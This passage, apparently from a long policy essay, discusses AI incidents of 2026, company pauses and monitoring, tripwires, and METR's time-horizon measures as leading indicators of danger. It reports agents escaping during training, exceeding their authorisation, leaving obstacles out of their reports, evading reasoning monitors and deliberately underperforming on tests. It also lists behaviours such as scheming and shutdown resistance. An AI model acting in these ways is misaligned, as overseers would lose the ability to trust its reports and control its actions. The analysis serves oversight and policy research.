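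Yudkowsky and Soares think a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready. They compare this to the Iraq war, when the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing a largely unrelated government, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. The precedent is uncomfortable because it suggests that prepared advocates can extend a policy to a new field whether or not the event supports it.

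Preparation also gives people a reason to exaggerate. One critic in the forum discussion thought that safety researchers could make only so many alarming claims before the public stopped listening. Another doubted that anything short of many deaths or major economic damage would get politicians to act.

### Narrow safeguards and shared ones

How far a response spreads depends partly on whether the safeguard works against only one danger or in several fields, although no safeguard covers everything.

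| Safeguard | Where it helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | Requests for help with biological weapons | Hacking, propaganda and escape |
| Software patch | Attacks that use one particular flaw | Every other flaw |
| Security of model weights | Misuse of a stolen model in any field | Misuse by customers; open-weight models |
| Monitoring of agents | Unauthorised actions of any kind | Agents running outside the developer's control |
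| Outside audit | Whatever the auditor is free to examine | Everything outside the auditor's remit |
| Pause in training | Every field, while it lasts | Existing models; rival developers |

A pause covers more fields than other safeguards do, but it adds little time unless it is long. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking, a two-week pause lasts only about a tenth of a doubling. A pause that short could still matter in a field where a response would otherwise arrive a few days late.

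Anthropic's biological safeguards of May 2025, the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, combined filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a more general safeguard, stronger security for the model's weights. The filters couldn't have stopped the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered four months later. The weight security was useful against any thief, but it didn't stop the spies because they used Claude through ordinary accounts.

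### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's first response to its agents' misbehaviour, the server repair of early July 2026, was narrow, but its response to the break-in was much broader. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed each kind of work to resume separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), other research and work on customer products continued.

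Monitoring changed more permanently. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

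These changes apply beyond hacking, since a monitor that detects data theft or an attempt to disable safeguards can also do so during a biology task. But the strictest isolation rules apply only to Astra, to models made for cyber work, and to other cyber-related tasks. They wouldn't automatically apply to a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking.

OpenAI responded similarly to a test result. In August it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cyber, so it delayed parts of the model's development and release, although Astra hadn't harmed anyone. Some of the added protection was specific to cyber. When testers tried to trick the models into giving prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also added a monitor for unauthorised actions, and warned customers that the monitor might interrupt work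 with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

The break-in should have been a weak warning by MIRI's conditions, because nobody died and no public service failed. It probably worked as well as it did because OpenAI's records showed conclusively who was responsible, and because one company could act without persuading a legislature. But MIRI would not count it as a success, because OpenAI later trained more capable models.

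### The second pause and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's changes over the summer didn't prevent another escape. The company had reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. In September an agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

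OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents OpenAI used to attack its own systems found weaknesses in almost every service with limited internet access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several more, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Cutting the connection makes it harder for a model in training to do harm outside the company, whatever its skills, but doesn't stop customers from misusing the finished model.

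OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September for reasons that went further beyond cyber. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both faults could cause trouble in any field; for example, a model running a laboratory could exceed its instructions as easily as one running a hacking test.

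OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it isn't clear whether the new model fixed the second fault. In system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It may still be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, because OpenAI compared it only with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That finding is worse for every field, because most of OpenAI's shared protection depends on monitoring.

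OpenAI has begun developing four scenarios for when a model crosses its Critical threshold in biology, which no model has yet done. This is the one clear sign of preparation spreading to that field. The cyber rating may have prompted the work, but biology had long been rated High, which would be reason enough.

### Anthropic's pauses and the pace of training

Anthropic also slowed down after finding that its models had broken into real organisations. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The halt applied only to cyber tests, but the pause could affect any skills the models were learning in those environments.

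Anthropic's largest delay came later. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. If his account is accurate, the delay was a shared safeguard that didn't need a specific warning, although it followed months of incidents across the industry.

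UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic has also started training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Smaller research projects continue, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time.

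Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when the security work is finished. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. But the company had already disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed.

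The sharper disagreement is about whether six weeks is nearly enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

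### Letters, accords and laws

The broadest request from inside the industry came in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. They worried that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, a concern that had little to do with any of the four fields. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development across the whole frontier, but did not call for an immediate pause.

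The statement came about a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but doesn't mention the break-in. At least one signatory, the computer scientist Dawn Song, pointed to cyber as evidence of how fast AI was advancing, citing tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws.

A later open letter covered only AI-related cyber risks. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations called for a coordinated response to them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Better cyber defence would also hinder escaped agents, but it would do little about risks from biology or persuasion.

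President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of which could apply to any danger. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

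The accord's implementation so far reflects the summer's break-ins. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would introduce controls to stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. If the auditors look mainly for models that break into other people's computers, the accord could be general in its wording and still change little about safeguards in biology.

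State and EU rules cover more fields, largely because legislators wrote them before the incidents of 2026. California's law, signed in September 2025, covers weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice also includes harmful manipulation. Such rules support the case for preparation, since a warning in one field can lead officials to enforce a rule that already covers the others. But officials may also act only in the field where the harm occurred. For example, Alabama's investigation of OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face breach.

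Amodei said earlier that much stronger action should wait for clearer evidence of concrete danger. He now wants a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and to undergo outside testing for biological threats, cyber threats and loss of control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei calls his proposals a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. Persuasion isn't among the main subjects of his proposed tests, and none of the responses to the 2026 incidents seems to have added a safeguard specifically for it.

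### When the response is more AI

Companies often respond to cyber warnings by using more AI for defence. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic said it should keep releasing models that attackers could misuse in this way because defenders need the same abilities. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

This can improve security, as when OpenAI's agents found holes in its training systems. But it brings none of the backlash that MIRI considers necessary, and it gives companies another reason to build models that are better at hacking. Those models may also be better at long unsupervised work, so strengthening cyber defence this way could bring autonomy closer to its closing threshold. A pandemic could give companies a similar excuse, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

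Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is more direct evidence against the idea that a warning in one field brings safeguards in others. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready, although it had already applied its biological safeguards and caught two serious misuse campaigns. The promise had covered every danger in its policy, so loosening it weakened a shared safeguard. Anthropic's concern about acting alone suggests that competition mattered more than the warnings did.

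Anthropic's actual pauses all came after it had weakened that promise. A formal commitment is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do, since it may pause without one or fail to pause despite one. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants, and a rival that is further behind may have little reason to join.

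## Choosing one field to watch as an early indicator

If one field reliably gave early warning of danger in the others, a government could follow a single measure in that field, called a leading indicator, instead of waiting for a warning in each. For example, it could tighten safeguards in biology and persuasion once models completed hacking tasks above a set length.

A useful leading indicator rises before the danger it is used to predict, and by a fairly steady margin. If hacking ability led biological ability by three months once and three years another time, nobody could plan around the lead. The indicator also has to be safe to measure, and to measure often. It needs room to keep rising, because once models score 100%, their scores can't go up as they become more dangerous. And a model shouldn't be able to do badly on the test on purpose without anyone noticing.

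It is hard to rule out that a model is failing a test on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning during METR's tests and helped show that the model probably wasn't underperforming deliberately. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence in the results. This approach works only if the developer is truthful and a monitor can interpret the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has since hidden most of its deliberate mistakes from such a monitor when told to. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

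### How a reliable lead can shrink

An indicator can have a perfect record and still give too little notice, because a lead in months depends on the speed of progress:

**lead time = doublings between the alarm and the danger × doubling time**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that abilities doubled every eight months and an indicator reached its alarm level six months before the danger arrived. The gap in ability between the two was three-quarters of a doubling. If that gap stays the same but abilities now double every four months, the warning shrinks to three months. A government that takes five months to respond used to have a month to spare and would now be two months late.

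The same six-month lead would shrink to about three and a half months at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for hacking in February 2026.

### Tripwires and limit evals

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was an early attempt to choose danger levels for several fields at once. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage. He uses "tripwire" to mean an ability that would require a developer to have strong safeguards ready, or else delay the model.

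He looked for abilities that might arrive fairly soon and would be hard to guard against. Each also had to create a real chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, even after people responded to the first incidents. Fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their detection before the losses grew too large.

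| Tripwire | How to test for it | Closest developer threshold now |
|---|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices with AI try safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty | Anthropic's CB-1; OpenAI's High in biology |
| Raise modest state weapons programmes to the level of top experts | People with some expertise try safe tasks that normally need top experts | Anthropic's CB-2; OpenAI's Critical in biology |
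| Make professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use AI to try to beat the best known cost per vote | Google's manipulation threshold |
| Raise a modest state hacking programme to the top tier | Hackers of that standard attack organisations that have agreed to it | OpenAI's Critical in cyber |
| Greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Specialists with early access try to find flaws faster | OpenAI's Critical in cyber |
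| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Models try real research work; analysts look for faster progress overall | Anthropic's doubling test; OpenAI's High in self-improvement |

The matches are loose. OpenAI's cyber level concerns what a model can do without human help, while Karnofsky's cyber tripwires mostly concern how much a model helps skilled people. Developers had versions of some of these thresholds before he wrote, so the overlap doesn't show that they followed him.

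Karnofsky also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice within about a year. An easier test, such as a quiz about pathogens, is reassuring only while models fail it, because a model that passes could be either safe or dangerous. A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test would remain to show this, so Karnofsky thinks people should act as though it could well be dangerous.

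The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to his limit eval for novices, but developers had newer models by the time its results appeared. Limit evals are therefore better as a final check than as a monthly indicator.

### How the candidates compare

The ratings in this table are judgements, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

| Candidate | Early, by a steady margin | Safe, frequent tests | Room to rise | Hard to fail secretly |
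|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Early, but not steady | Frequent; safe only with strict isolation | Little | Partly |
| Automated AI research | Probably early | Mostly inside companies | Yes | Partly |
| Long-task autonomy | Probably early | Yes, but slow to update | Little until late 2026 | Partly |
| Biology questions | Very early | Yes | Little | No |
| Persuasion | Unclear | Yes, with volunteers | Yes | No |

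Hacking is easy to measure, but the tests can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in began in one. They also soon stop being useful, as AISI found when two models solved Zero Energy sooner than it had predicted. Counting the new flaws that specialists find with AI, as Karnofsky suggested, would leave more room to measure improvement, but people would still have to check which flaws were real.

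Progress in cyber is a weaker predictor of progress in biology than of progress in autonomy, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains suggested. If developers keep training heavily on code, models' hacking skills could pull further ahead of their biology skills, and a cyber alarm would then warn of biological danger years too early. Officials might have stopped paying attention by the time the danger arrived.

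Biology questions can give a warning too early. On AISI's open-ended questions, an alarm set at expert level would have gone off more than a year before the mid-2025 models, which still gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory. The questions are cheap to run and useful for ruling out weak models, but most leading models are now too strong to be ruled out this way.

An advantage of watching persuasion is that researchers can test it on the people it might affect. Karnofsky's proposed measure, the cost of each changed vote, also has no obvious limit, since the cost can keep falling. He thought a large improvement might be a general warning that AI could manipulate its developers' staff. But post-training alone seems to have made GPT-4o much more persuasive, so persuasion can probably jump without a similar jump in general ability. A jump in persuasion might therefore not be a sign of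 progress in hacking or biology.

### AI research as the indicator

Karnofsky left some dangers off his list because another tripwire could serve as an early sign of them, and he relied on AI research for much of this. He expected AI to automate AI research before most other research, because developers deliberately train for it, experiments give quick results and little of the work is physical. Because faster AI research could speed up every field, it would also be a sign to governments that the leads they had relied on were shrinking, even if it gave no warning of a particular danger.

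Most evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development has come from developers. METR provided an outside check in November 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

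The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. The concern is reasonable, but it means an important part of the indicator may have to stay secret.

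Outsiders also learn about progress late. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. About six weeks later, METR put it at 1.9 times, partly because it could include models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had made a single jump.

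Even people with inside data may disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one. The company said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached it, but after reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought they had. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence about the company's overall pace.

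METR has also developed a measure that doesn't depend on a company's records. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best made the training about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

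The horizon in dollars could keep rising for a long time, but competitors in the contest may run out of improvements to find. They had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. One contest is also a narrow sample of AI research.

### Where METR's task suite runs out

METR's time horizon looks like a good compromise because hacking, AI research and escape from a developer's control all require long unsupervised work, but METR can place a model on the scale only if the test suite includes tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's range for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. A government with an alarm set at 40 hours couldn't have told whether the model had passed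 that level or was still up to three doublings short.

In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite is too easy to measure further progress only if a 50% success rate is good enough. It can still measure plenty of progress at 80% or 95%, and a stricter standard makes sense for attacks that have to be reliable. But a model that succeeds 95% of the time would fail only one or two of 31 long tasks, so a single faulty task could distort the result.

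A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lead of two doublings could therefore be short on one part of the scale and long on another.

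The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon would fall by about 25% if all its failures on short tasks were changed to passes. This is probably because METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together. Failures on short tasks make the curve flatter, which moves the point of 50% success towards longer tasks.

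METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* highlights limits that METR itself has listed: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, and few tasks punish mistakes. On a defended network, people work against the attacker, and one mistake may expose the whole attack. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of the real tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

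METR addressed some of this in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks and tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can still improve on these tasks, but experts have to mark work like the evaluation designs, which makes frequent testing harder. METR already warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models late and skip others.

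### Counting behaviour instead of ability

Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, so an ability score is only a partial guide. The Institute for Security and Technology instead tracks seven kinds of behaviour:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its operators don't share
- manipulating vulnerable users or its operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
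- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradually losing its good behaviour over time.

The institute has found evidence of all seven, some of it from products in use, so the two lowest levels of its warning scale can no longer provide advance warning. Level 3 covers several incidents in deployed systems that show a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, and the kind of concealment and harm seen in the Hugging Face break-in.

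In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who helped design the scale, gives a simpler test for moving from level 3 to level 4: whether people can still reverse the situation. The two versions can conflict. People stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests level 3 by Verma's test. A government that tied emergency powers to level 4 would have to decide beforehand which version to use.

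The scale doesn't rely on a test that models could outgrow, and it gives officials a reason to intervene before control fails completely. But its upper levels depend on incidents that somebody has found and reported. The scale also fits the institute's expectation that control will erode gradually. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about sudden jumps, the rating could go from 2 to 5 with no time to act.

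### Why nobody can yet estimate the lead

To estimate how much warning an indicator gives, researchers need past cases in which it reached its alarm level and the danger arrived later. There are no complete cases, because no field is known to have passed its closing threshold. The nearest substitute is the dates on which developers declared that a field had reached a threshold. But several of those declarations were only precautionary, and OpenAI's give conflicting orders, with biology first to reach High and cyber first to reach Critical.

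A few more cases wouldn't help much. Suppose researchers had observed three leads, of 4, 7 and 13 months (invented figures). The average is 8 months, but the usual 95% range for the true average runs from about −3 to 19 months, which includes zero. Even that range assumes the cases are independent, which successive models from one company are not.

Successful warnings would also leave gaps in the record. If a government acted on a warning and the harm never occurred, nobody would learn how much advance notice the warning had given.

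Until there is a better record, a government could base its alarm level on how long it takes to respond. If it needs ten months and abilities might soon double every three months, the alarm level can be no higher than about a tenth of the danger level, which is 3.3 doublings below it. If abilities double every eight months, the alarm level can be a little over two-fifths of the danger level. The government would still have to estimate the danger level, which is hardest in persuasion and biology.
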